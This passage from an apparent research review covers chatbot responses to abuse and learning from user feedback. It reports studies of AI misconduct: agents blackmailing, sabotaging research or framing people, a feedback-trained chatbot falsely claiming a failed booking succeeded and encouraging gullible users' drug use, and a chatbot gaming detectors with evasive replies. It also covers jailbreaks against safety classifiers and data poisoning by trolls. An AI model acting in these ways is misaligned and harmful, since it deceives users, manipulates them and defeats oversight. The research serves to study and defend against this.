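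A demonstration shows the model one good reply, while a rating can be applied to any reply the model writes, including ones nobody demonstrated. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, compared demonstrations and ratings on a BlenderBot with 90 million parameters. They first trained it on ProsocialDialog and Facebook's collection of provocations, which reduced the share of its replies flagged as toxic from 15.4% to 14.13% on 1.5 million comments from 4chan. As with Prost, some of the remaining flagged replies may be objections that the detectors misclassified.

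In the next stage, the chatbot wrote replies to such comments and three toxicity detectors rated them. The reward for each reply was

R = R₀ − λD

where R₀ is +1 for an acceptable reply and −1 for a toxic one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot and a copy from before this stage. The penalty λD discourages the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier language, much like He and Glass's second update. This training reduced the rate of toxic replies on the test comments from 23.9% to 4.9%. However, the detectors that gave the rewards were also the measure of success. With longer training, the chatbot began to answer many messages by saying that it was not sure what the user was talking about. The detectors accept this reply, but it is hardly a good one.

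Assistants learn how to respond to abuse during instruction training and preference training, along with their other behavior. Ajayi and colleagues describe how Meta had annotators write prompts that would provoke unsafe answers, then write safe and helpful answers to them. Meta then used reinforcement learning from people's preferences. The written answers serve the same purpose as ProsocialDialog. Training on these preferences makes some replies less likely, as negative training does, but also makes better replies more likely.

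The GPT-3 results in the table above give an early indication of what such training can do. The version trained to follow instructions gave offensive replies to 2.7% of the threads, compared with 41.0% for the original. But it disagreed with offensive comments less often, and 90% of its replies were neutral. Kim and colleagues argue that a user can take a neutral reply to an abusive remark as approval.

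Developers have since tried to train models to give better answers than a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's written policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones. Helpful answers include those that refuse the request but offer something useful instead. Because the rewards and penalties depend on what the model writes, a suspicious question can still get a safe partial answer. OpenAI reports that the method made GPT-5 more helpful than its predecessor o3, and safer on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

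Anthropic described a similar combination in January 2026, when it published a new "constitution" explaining how it wants its Claude models to behave and why. Claude uses this document to generate training data for its successors, including conversations in which the document's principles matter, responses that follow them and rankings of possible responses.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that demonstrations need to include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied situations in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the examples by their scores from the company's preference model worked even less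 well.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. (Other researchers keep a prompt in the training examples to limit what the model learns from them.) With the best of these extra instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. The actions in the examples stayed the same, but the new responses explained them.

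The most efficient training data was quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

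Kutasov and colleagues think that a model reverts to what it learned in pre-training when a situation falls outside its safety training. The Facebook researchers made the same argument in 2020 about chatbots that had never seen a good response to abuse. But blackmail by an AI agent is very different from agreeing with a bigot, and nobody has shown that reasons help as much in casual conversation.

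### Changing word probabilities while the model writes

Other methods leave the trained network alone and change the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Villate-Castillo and colleagues describe two of them. The Plug and Play Language Model uses a small classifier to guide the text towards a wanted property. DExperts runs two extra language models beside the main one, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. For each possible token, it combines their probabilities as

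p(new) ∝ p(main) × [p(expert) / p(anti-expert)]^α

where α sets the strength and the sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the main model gives "stupid" a probability of 4%, the expert 1% and the anti-expert 8%. (These numbers are invented.) With α = 1, the probability falls to an eighth, or 0.5% before rescaling. If the expert and the anti-expert agree about a word, its probability hardly changes.

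This catches more than a list of banned words because it takes account of the text so far. But it relies on differences in wording between toxic and clean text, so it may do little to prevent a reply like "I know, right?" to a slur. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also warn that steering a model towards text that a detector rates as clean can make replies incoherent. The Berkeley researchers found that the strongest settings of methods of this kind do the most damage to text in African-American English.

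More recent methods steer the network's internal activity, and some are designed to change the content of the reply as well as its tone. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that preserves the model's refusals while steering the rest of the response towards an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### Classifiers on today's assistants

Facebook's two-stage models checked messages with a separate classifier, and developers still use this arrangement, mostly against more dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version. A language model used a written list of permitted and forbidden content to produce training examples for two classifiers, one to check the user's message and another to check the reply. In 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says this increase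 was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the next version, designed to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The old output classifier checked the reply without the user's message, so people could get past it with replies that looked harmless on their own. The new one checks both together. A chatbot's agreement with a bigoted message can also look harmless when the reply is checked alone.

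Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of computation, so the new system starts with a linear probe. The probe takes the numbers that the assistant's network has already computed for each token, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. A high total suggests harmful content. The system averages these totals over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word cannot trigger the probe. The researchers estimate that for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

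When the probe's score is high, a larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic when Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The table compares this system with the earlier versions. The last column counts the attacks that succeeded on more than five of eight forbidden questions in tests where people tried to get detailed answers.

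| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Refusals in real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for message and reply | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

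The clearest improvement is the drop in extra computing, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of the computing used to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a different measurement, and their table lists 0.073% for the older design. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one in the new system could be luck.

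Harmful exchanges are so rare that most refusals can be wrong even when the refusal rate is low. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) gives the example of an automatic grader of chatbot replies. People judged 146 of 5,000 items harmful. The grader got more than 93% of the items right, but it found only 70 of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 233 others. Particular words triggered 143 of the false alarms. Most of the harmful content it missed was presented as education or explanation.

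### Who decides what is acceptable

All of these methods require someone to decide first what a chatbot may say. He and Glass did this by writing a list of sentences. Baheti and colleagues left the decision to crowdworkers and trained classifiers on their labels. The steering methods depend on the judgement of whoever separated the toxic text from the clean. OpenAI and Anthropic write policies, which their models help turn into training data.

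Kim and colleagues report that nearly all the workers whose judgement they used lived in the United States, and that most were white and liberal-leaning. The researchers warn that the rules of thumb may not suit other cultures or later times, and that people have often used a majority's norms to justify oppressing minorities. They therefore published the individual safety labels so that others can see where the workers disagreed.

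Norms change, which is an argument for keeping the decision outside the chatbot. Kim and colleagues built a separate model called Canary that reads a conversation and writes the rules of thumb that apply. Developers can update Canary without retraining the chatbot. When Kim and colleagues added Canary's rules to GPT-3's prompt, judges preferred the resulting replies two to three times as often as GPT-3's usual ones. Anthropic's researchers can likewise adapt their classifiers to new threats by changing the written rules, according to a passage from the original paper that Willison (2025) quotes in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They still have to train new classifiers, but not a new assistant.

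Villate-Castillo and colleagues object that such safety layers leave the toxic behaviour inside the model, where it can reappear if the layer fails or somebody removes it, so they prefer to change the model itself. But training does not reliably remove the behaviour either. When Facebook fine-tuned its model on polite conversation, the model lost the caution it had learned in pre-training. Maini and colleagues found that their models complied with harmful requests again after harmless training in mathematics. Kutasov and colleagues, however, report that the improvements they made with documents about good conduct survived later reinforcement learning.

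A model that has learned about harmful content may also be easier to check. Anthropic's probe relies on the assistant's internal activity, so it presumably works only if the assistant represents harmful and harmless text differently. In the 4chan experiment, models trained on more abusive text separated the two more clearly.

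## Simulations of chatbots that train on their own users

A popular chatbot has far more conversations after its release than its developers could pay people to write. Training on these conversations is cheap, but nobody has checked what the users wrote. Researchers have mostly studied what can go wrong by using paid workers or simulated users. Their chatbots and task agents improved by learning from users' reactions, but a few bad examples could undo the improvement. The methods for removing such examples failed against users who sent only offensive text and marked it as safe.

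### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot, which takes new training examples from its own conversations. They first trained it on the ConvAI2 conversations between crowdworkers. The chatbot is a retrieval system that ranks 127,712 replies from those conversations and sends the top one.

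After each user message, a satisfaction classifier estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how happy the user is with the conversation. This is feasible because people tend to object when a reply makes no sense. Crowdworkers provided the training data by rating the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a 1 as dissatisfied and anything from 3 to 5 as satisfied, and dropped the 2s. With 1,000 such examples, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with at most 0.56 for predicting mistakes from the chatbot's uncertainty about its reply.

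If the estimate is above 0.5, the user's message becomes a training example, and the chatbot learns to respond with that message in a similar conversation. In small talk, both speakers have the same role, so the chatbot can learn what to say from what the user says.

If the estimate is below 0.5, the chatbot apologises and asks what it should have said. In one conversation, a user asked the chatbot about its last mistake, and it replied that it had a toothpick business. The user objected, and when the chatbot asked for a better reply, the user wrote "told me about a recent mistake". That would make no sense as the chatbot's reply, and only 53% of a sample of 200 such answers could have been used word for word as replies. The researchers therefore trained the chatbot to predict the user's answer as a separate task, using the same network. The two tasks require much the same understanding of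 the conversation.

They measured progress by how often the chatbot ranked a person's actual response first among 20 candidates. A chatbot trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between people did so 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 imitated messages and 60,000 answers to its question raised the figure to 39.7%. With all 131,000 human examples to start from, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Twenty thousand answers helped about as much as 60,000 imitated messages.

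Training the chatbot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%, or to 22.7% when the researchers kept only the replies that a satisfaction classifier had approved. Good replies were hard for a classifier to recognise, while the signs of a bad one, such as a confused "what?", varied little between conversations.

Hancock and colleagues did not filter the users' messages. They found afterwards that some workers had misunderstood the instructions or responded badly, and assumed that a public chatbot would receive similarly noisy messages. But these were paid workers told to talk as they would to someone they had just met, whereas some users of a public chatbot want to corrupt it. The satisfaction classifier detects complaints, so it would presumably rate a user who made bigoted remarks cheerfully as satisfied, and the chatbot would learn to imitate the remarks. The classifier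 also misses some complaints. In one published conversation, a user objected that a reply had nothing to do with the question, but the chatbot continued as if the user were satisfied, so under the system's rules the complaint became a response to imitate.

The design did limit the damage, because users could change which stored replies the chatbot preferred but could not add new ones. A chatbot that composes its own sentences has no such limit.

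### Helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied what happens when some users are trolls. They trained a safety classifier, not a chatbot, on their benchmark, SafetyMix, in which each simulated user supplies about ten messages labelled safe or unsafe.

The experiments use 30,000 real messages that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier study. Half were meant to fool a classifier, and 10% are unsafe. The researchers knew the correct labels, so they could corrupt them in a controlled way. Simulated "helpers" label everything correctly, while trolls mislabel in one of six ways. Each experiment had only 200 messages for training and 24 for validation, because the task would have been too easy with more. The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving equal weight to errors on safe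 and unsafe ones, so guessing would produce an error rate of 50%.

Ju and colleagues tried to find the bad labels without knowing who the trolls were. They split the training messages into three parts, trained a classifier on two of them and had it label the third, repeating this until every message had a prediction. They then tested three ways of removing data. The first dropped each message whose user label disagreed with the prediction. The second dropped all messages from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. The third dropped the worst users first, then any remaining messages whose labels disagreed with the predictions.

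They also tried a softer version that gives each message x a score and removes the messages with low scores:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x)

f(x) = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)

Here y is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and p is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe. So f(x) is the probability that the user's label is right, according to the classifier. The term g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. With α = 1, the user's record doesn't matter. (The paper's text gives α = 0 for this case, which does not fit its formula.)

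For example, suppose a user marks a message as safe and the classifier gives it a 60% chance of being unsafe, so f is 0.4. Let α and the removal threshold both be 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the message scores 0.65 and stays. If they average 0.3, it scores 0.35 and is removed.

The table shows the classifier's error rate when half the users were helpers and the other half behaved as described. The last column shows the error rate when the researchers used their knowledge of the trolls to remove the bad data perfectly.

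| Behaviour of the trolls | No removal | By example | By user | Combined | Score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls, all users are helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Reverse 80% of labels on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
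| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Label 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Send only difficult unsafe text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Trolls who reversed most of their labels raised the error rate from 4% to 31%, and the combined method reduced it to 12%. The method did little harm when there were no trolls. Removing whole users was less effective on its own, partly because a troll who reverses 80% of the labels still labels the other 20% correctly.

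All four methods in the table increased the error rate when trolls sent only unsafe text and marked it safe. The combined method raised it from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues suspect the cause is the lack of any correctly labelled examples of such difficult text. This is plausible, because if a tenth of the helpers' 100 messages were unsafe, the training data had about 10 correct labels for unsafe text and 100 wrong ones. A classifier trained on that mixture will tend to label unsafe text as safe. Consistent with this, 71% of the messages that removal by example threw out came from helpers. But the lack of correct labels can't be the whole explanation, because removal by user threw out only trolls' messages and still did worst.

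This failure matters more than the others for a chatbot that learns by imitation, because ordinary conversations have no labels. Training on everything users write has the same effect as labeling every insult safe.

Ju and colleagues then tested their method on logs of conversations between the public and Meta's BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three workers judged whether each of 527 messages from 81 conversations was a good response, and the majority decided. The researchers scored the messages with an existing safety classifier, using its estimate in place of f. Averaging in the scores of the user's other messages identified bad messages more accurately than scoring each message alone. The classifier had learned from separate data that the users could not corrupt, which is probably why the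 method worked without labels. The team did not train a chatbot on the cleaned logs or repeat the cycle to see whether errors build up.

### Several users rate the same message

In SafetyMix, each message has one label from one user. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) borrows a method from automated essay marking, where several people grade each essay because some are stricter than others. A statistical model of these "rater effects" estimates the graders' habits and the right grades together. For chatbot safety, the method needs several users to rate each message, and it does not use the message's text.

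The model assumes that the messages fall into two groups, and that each user has a certain probability of marking a message from each group as safe. A program starts with a guess at these probabilities and uses them to estimate which group each message belongs to. It then re-estimates the probabilities from the groups, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

A troll who reliably gives the wrong label is as informative as a helper. Suppose helpers are right 95% of the time and trolls are wrong 95% of the time. Four trolls mark a message as safe and one helper marks it as unsafe. If the message is unsafe, the probability of these five labels is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If it is safe, the probability is 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000003. The message is almost certainly unsafe, although a majority vote would label it safe.

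The program can sort the messages into two groups, but the labels alone cannot show which group is safe. Ilagan assumes the larger group is safe, since a decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. If most messages in a batch were unsafe, this assumption would reverse the labels.

Fifty simulated users labelled 200 messages, with five users per message. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When the same number of trolls labelled at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote, because random labels have no pattern to exploit. The method has to leave out users who give every message the same label, which would include SafetyMix's trolls who mark everything safe. Ilagan did not have the computing power to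 compare the method directly with the Meta team's methods. It also requires users to label about five times as many messages, some of which may come from strangers' private conversations.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to preference training. Standard methods treat an answer that won by three votes to two the same as one that won by five to nothing. Huang and colleagues estimate how reliable each annotator is and give more weight to pairs on which the reliable ones agree, although an evenly split pair still keeps half its weight. They report better results than standard preference training.

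Unlike these experiments, *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, a 2023 paper from Virginia Tech, tested a chatbot under deliberate attack. It showed that malicious users could make a chatbot toxic if it regularly trained on their conversations, and that existing filters gave limited protection. Hillel (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user's ratings could change a language model's behaviour for all its users.

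### An agent that trains every night

Users can also give bad feedback without meaning harm, for example by being polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small task agents that trained each night on their own work from the day before. Most of the 127 simulated runs lasted 14 days, and some lasted as long as a year.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day, an agent with 600 million parameters worked through 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user reacted to each result. A "judge" then selected the attempts the agent should learn from. Each night, the program trained a small set of extra weights on the accepted attempts and some recent ones, leaving the original network unchanged. A fixed test of 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100, measured progress. The agent initially scored about 13.

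In the first experiment, the user reacted plainly to the result or said nothing. The judges led to very different scores, averaged over four or five runs each:

| Who decided what to learn from | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own score for the purchase | 62 | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | – | 42 |
| The agent itself | 55 | 27 |
| The agent itself, after reading the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |
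| Nobody (no training) | – | 14 |

An agent that judged its own work improved almost as fast as one with access to the true result, then lost most of what it had gained. In five year-long runs, agents that also read the user's reaction peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5 on average. In the one year-long run where the true result was used to judge the work, the agent finished at 61. Three other designs for the extra weights did not prevent the decline either.

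Agents that judged their own attempts accepted many failures, which made up 17% to 47% of their training examples. The comparison with agents judged by the true result is imperfect, because all the other agents could also retry a failed task and train on the pair of attempts.

Kongsilp then gave the scoring to a separate small model that sees only the request and the user's reaction. The agent's training never changes this model, so the agent cannot corrupt the scoring. The small model's first version did fairly well with the plain user. Kongsilp next used simulated users who reacted more like people, with vague remarks, complaints and polite thanks. When the agent bought nothing, half of these users gave up, often politely. One thanked the agent for trying and left, and the second version of the small model gave that reaction the top score.

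Three of the five runs with this reader collapsed on the first day after training, scoring between 0 and 3, and never recovered. Each had learned from one, two or three polite give-ups on the first night. Few attempts had passed the reader by then, so a single failure could make up most of that night's training data. Across all versions of the reader, seven runs learned from a failure on the first night, and six of them ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen runs, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

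A collapse reinforces itself because an agent that has learned to leave without buying fails at every task, so any thanks it gets the next day are for failures. At least 96% of all the lessons in the three collapsed runs were failed attempts. The failures are therefore partly a consequence of the collapse, which weakens the study's broadest result, a correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures among a run's lessons and its score on day 14.

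The third version of the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Its labelling guide helped, because it contained an example almost identical to the give-up that the second version had misread. Four of the five runs with the third version were between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had collapsed after learning from one give-up on the first night.

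Scores in the four good runs then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Agents with the true result as judge still scored 62 on day 60. The lessons in the four runs had stayed clean, with at most 10% failures, but there were only about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 with the true result as judge. The shortage of lessons may have caused the decline, although agents in an earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. To test this, Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-result judge to two lessons a day.

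These agents gained or lost a narrow skill. Before training, they completed a purchase on 19% of the exam tasks. After two weeks of training judged by the true result, they did so on 99%, but the products they bought matched the requests no better than before. Collapsed agents bought something on 4% of the tasks. Learning what to say to an abusive user is a subtler task, and a chatbot might improve or decay quite differently at it.

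### Thanks for work the customer cannot check

The shop's simulated users knew whether the agent had bought the right thing. Kongsilp also tested the agents on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation where agents change bookings and orders in a database the customer never sees. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. In one conversation, the customer asked to cancel all their flights, and the agent did not complete the task. But the customer thanked it warmly, and the reader gave the reaction the top score with 99% confidence.

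The reader had understood the customer correctly, but the customer was wrong about the result. Over 30 days, 80% of the attempts the reader accepted were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. The share of exam tasks completed by the larger agents, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4%.

The larger agents that learned only from real successes also declined, from 23% to 13%, so bad lessons were not the only problem. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. About three quarters of the successes came from airline tasks, which are easier for small models. These agents improved on airline tasks, from 28% to 35%, but got much worse at telephone support, which they never practised. The evidence against learning from thanks is clearest on the airline tasks, where agents that relied on customers' reactions fell from 25% to 2%.

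A chatbot trained directly on user ratings can learn to exploit information that the user cannot see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Meta language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

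In another setting, users asked for support with harmful habits such as drug use. Some of them, whom the researchers had described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged the habit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when such users made up only 2% of the total, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably see nothing wrong.

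Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left the chatbot with subtler ways of manipulating users. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings are not typical of real users, but their argument requires only a small minority to rate this way.

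Even praise for good behaviour can be risky to train on. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly retrained a model on its own answers to 20 harmful requests, all of which it had answered safely at the start. A simulated user praised its refusals and never wrote anything abusive or gave a false rating. The training moved the model towards the answers it would have given if it had seen the user's comments. On a separate test, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 31% to as much as 55%.

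Most of these recent studies used language models to simulate users, but simulated users behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations that people and simulated users had with the same kind of chatbot. The people were less sycophantic than the chatbot, while the simulated users were more sycophantic than it almost from the start. People and the chatbot each became more sycophantic when the other did, but the chatbot became less sycophantic in response to a simulated user's sycophancy. Simulations may therefore overstate how often users thank a chatbot for a failure and understate how much real users and chatbots increase each other's sycophancy.

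## What data from deployed chatbots shows about learning from users

Chatbots have improved by training on real conversations with the public, but only when the training distinguished good replies from bad ones. Training them to imitate the logs without that distinction made them worse. Most of the gains were in ordinary conversation rather than in dealing with abuse. Training on some signals from users' behaviour also produced unwanted habits, such as picking quarrels and saying goodbye too early.

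### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, on a public website. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could use a menu to mark the reply as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad for some other reason. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. A safety classifier and a word list checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages, and the chatbot changed the subject if either check flagged one. *BlenderBot 3* reports that the model did not learn during these conversations and that Meta planned to retrain it later in large batches.

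*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the data Meta collected. Meta released more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met this threshold. Three crowdworkers then judged each message in a sample of about 13,000.

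| Crowdworkers' judgement | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages: good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Chatbot's replies: good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Users' messages: inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot's replies: inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The chatbot was much less offensive than the people talking to it. But these rates are based on what users saw after safety checks had replaced the replies they caught, so they don't measure how often the model itself produced something offensive.

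Only 31% of users rated any replies, and they rated about 4% of the replies, with likes and dislikes almost evenly split. At the overall rate of 1.1%, the chatbot gave roughly 30,000 inappropriate replies in this period. Users reported 2,272 replies as inappropriate, but the crowdworkers considered almost half of those good. User reports therefore covered fewer than one in ten of the inappropriate replies.

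A like is also weak evidence of a reply's quality. Crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the replies that users liked and 82.5% of those that nobody rated. Dislikes were more informative, since the workers approved of only 38.4% of the replies marked off topic and 53.2% of those marked nonsensical.

### Learning from good and bad replies

With so few ratings, the team trained a reward model to label the rest of the data. This model is a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good. When trained on 94,428 ratings from users, it was right 80.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.0% when the team dropped users whose ratings often disagreed with the model's predictions, which is one of Ju and colleagues' methods for detecting trolls. Accuracy was 88.8% when the model was trained on only 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers, although paid crowdworkers had also labelled the test data.

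The chatbot learned good replies by ordinary maximum-likelihood training. For bad replies, the team used the CRINGE loss, which several of its members had introduced with other colleagues in 2022. At each token of a bad reply, the program samples another token that the model considers likely in that position. The loss is

−log [p(alternative) / (p(alternative) + p(bad token))]

If the bad token has a probability of 6% and the alternative 3%, the CRINGE loss is 1.10. If training changes these to 1% and 9%, the loss falls to 0.11. Unlike He and Glass's negative training, this method supplies a replacement for each bad token, but the replacement comes from the model's own predictions and may be no better.

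The team first compared ways of using the logs on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, scoring the results with the reward model.

| Data added to the training | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Everything the chatbot wrote | 84.2% |
| Replies that users had rated, with the CRINGE loss | 85.1% |
| Replies the reward model labelled good | 90.3% |
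| Replies it labelled good or bad, with the CRINGE loss | 90.4% |
| The same, followed by a second round on the new model's replies | 94.5% |

Imitating users made the chatbot worse, as the theory of imitation predicts when a third of their messages are poor. Users' ratings helped only a little until the reward model extended them to unrated replies. The reward model both chose the examples and graded the outcome, so the scores in the later rows are probably too high. But word overlap with expert-written replies also improved, from 16.5 to 17.8 for the best version. The benefit of the bad examples is clearer on this measure, which was 17.5 when the model learned from both good and bad replies and 16.6 when it learned only from good ones.

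Xu and colleagues then trained the full model, with 175 billion parameters, for three rounds and named it BlenderBot 3x. They discarded good replies from conversations with users who had written something unsafe. Crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of the new model's replies, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. They saw only replies to contexts that the team considered safe, so these ratings don't measure how the model handles provocation. In the public deployment, likes rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of replies and dislikes fell from 1.63% to 1.40%.

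The results on provocation are less encouraging and come from the smaller model. In the most hostile conversations from the logs, a safety classifier rated 64.2% of the original model's replies as safe, compared with 59.8% after training on good and bad replies. Safety was one of many qualities the reward model had learned to score, and some of the replies labelled good may still have been unsafe.

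The team therefore returned to changing the training targets, the method Facebook had tried in 2020. They replaced each unsafe reply with a sentence saying that the subject seemed sensitive and suggesting another topic. The classifier then rated 99.4% of replies in the hostile conversations as safe, but the model used the sentence everywhere, and the reward model rated only 39.7% of its replies in general as good. Varying the sentence so that it named the topic raised this to 87.7%. When the team also used the CRINGE loss to discourage such sentences in harmless conversations, the figure returned to 90.4%, with 99.6% of replies in hostile conversations rated safe. This largely solves the problem with the 2020 model, which changed the subject in two-thirds of its replies. The near-perfect safety scores are doubtful, though, because the same classifier had selected the unsafe training examples.

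Users also attacked the chatbot differently from paid crowdworkers. The deployed safety classifier, which had been trained on messages from crowdworkers and on Wikipedia comments, scored an F1 of 51.4 (out of 100) on unsafe messages from the deployment. This score is low partly because any unsafe reply in the logs is one the classifier had missed. Training on labelled messages from the deployment raised the F1 to 98.4, but lowered it from 86.2 to 78.7 on one collection of adversarial messages from crowdworkers.

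### Reading quality from how users react

Most users never press a feedback button, but nearly all react to a reply in some way, whether by answering at length, answering curtly, getting angry or leaving. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested such signals on 3.1 million BlenderBot replies. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation whether a reply would get the desired reaction. The 3-billion-parameter chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one. The chatbot itself stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the classifier's choices.

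Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the usual ones. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. A language model classified replies by whether they were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Desired reaction from the user | Lead over usual replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
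|---|---|---|---|
| Usual replies, no selection | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the leads from selecting for 20-word answers and for joyful answers were significant at the 5% level. Selecting for any answer at all did not improve the chatbot and made it more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that it provoked people into writing once more. A long answer can also be a tirade. Selecting for joy halved the controversial replies, but the researchers point out that such a chatbot may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice or a user's bad day. Almost every signal made the chatbot ask for information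 more often, and some of its questions were off topic.

Meta later tried using a signal that users were pleased on a far larger scale. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million examples to predict hearts. They used its predictions as a reward in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Real users tested three versions, sending each at least a million prompts.

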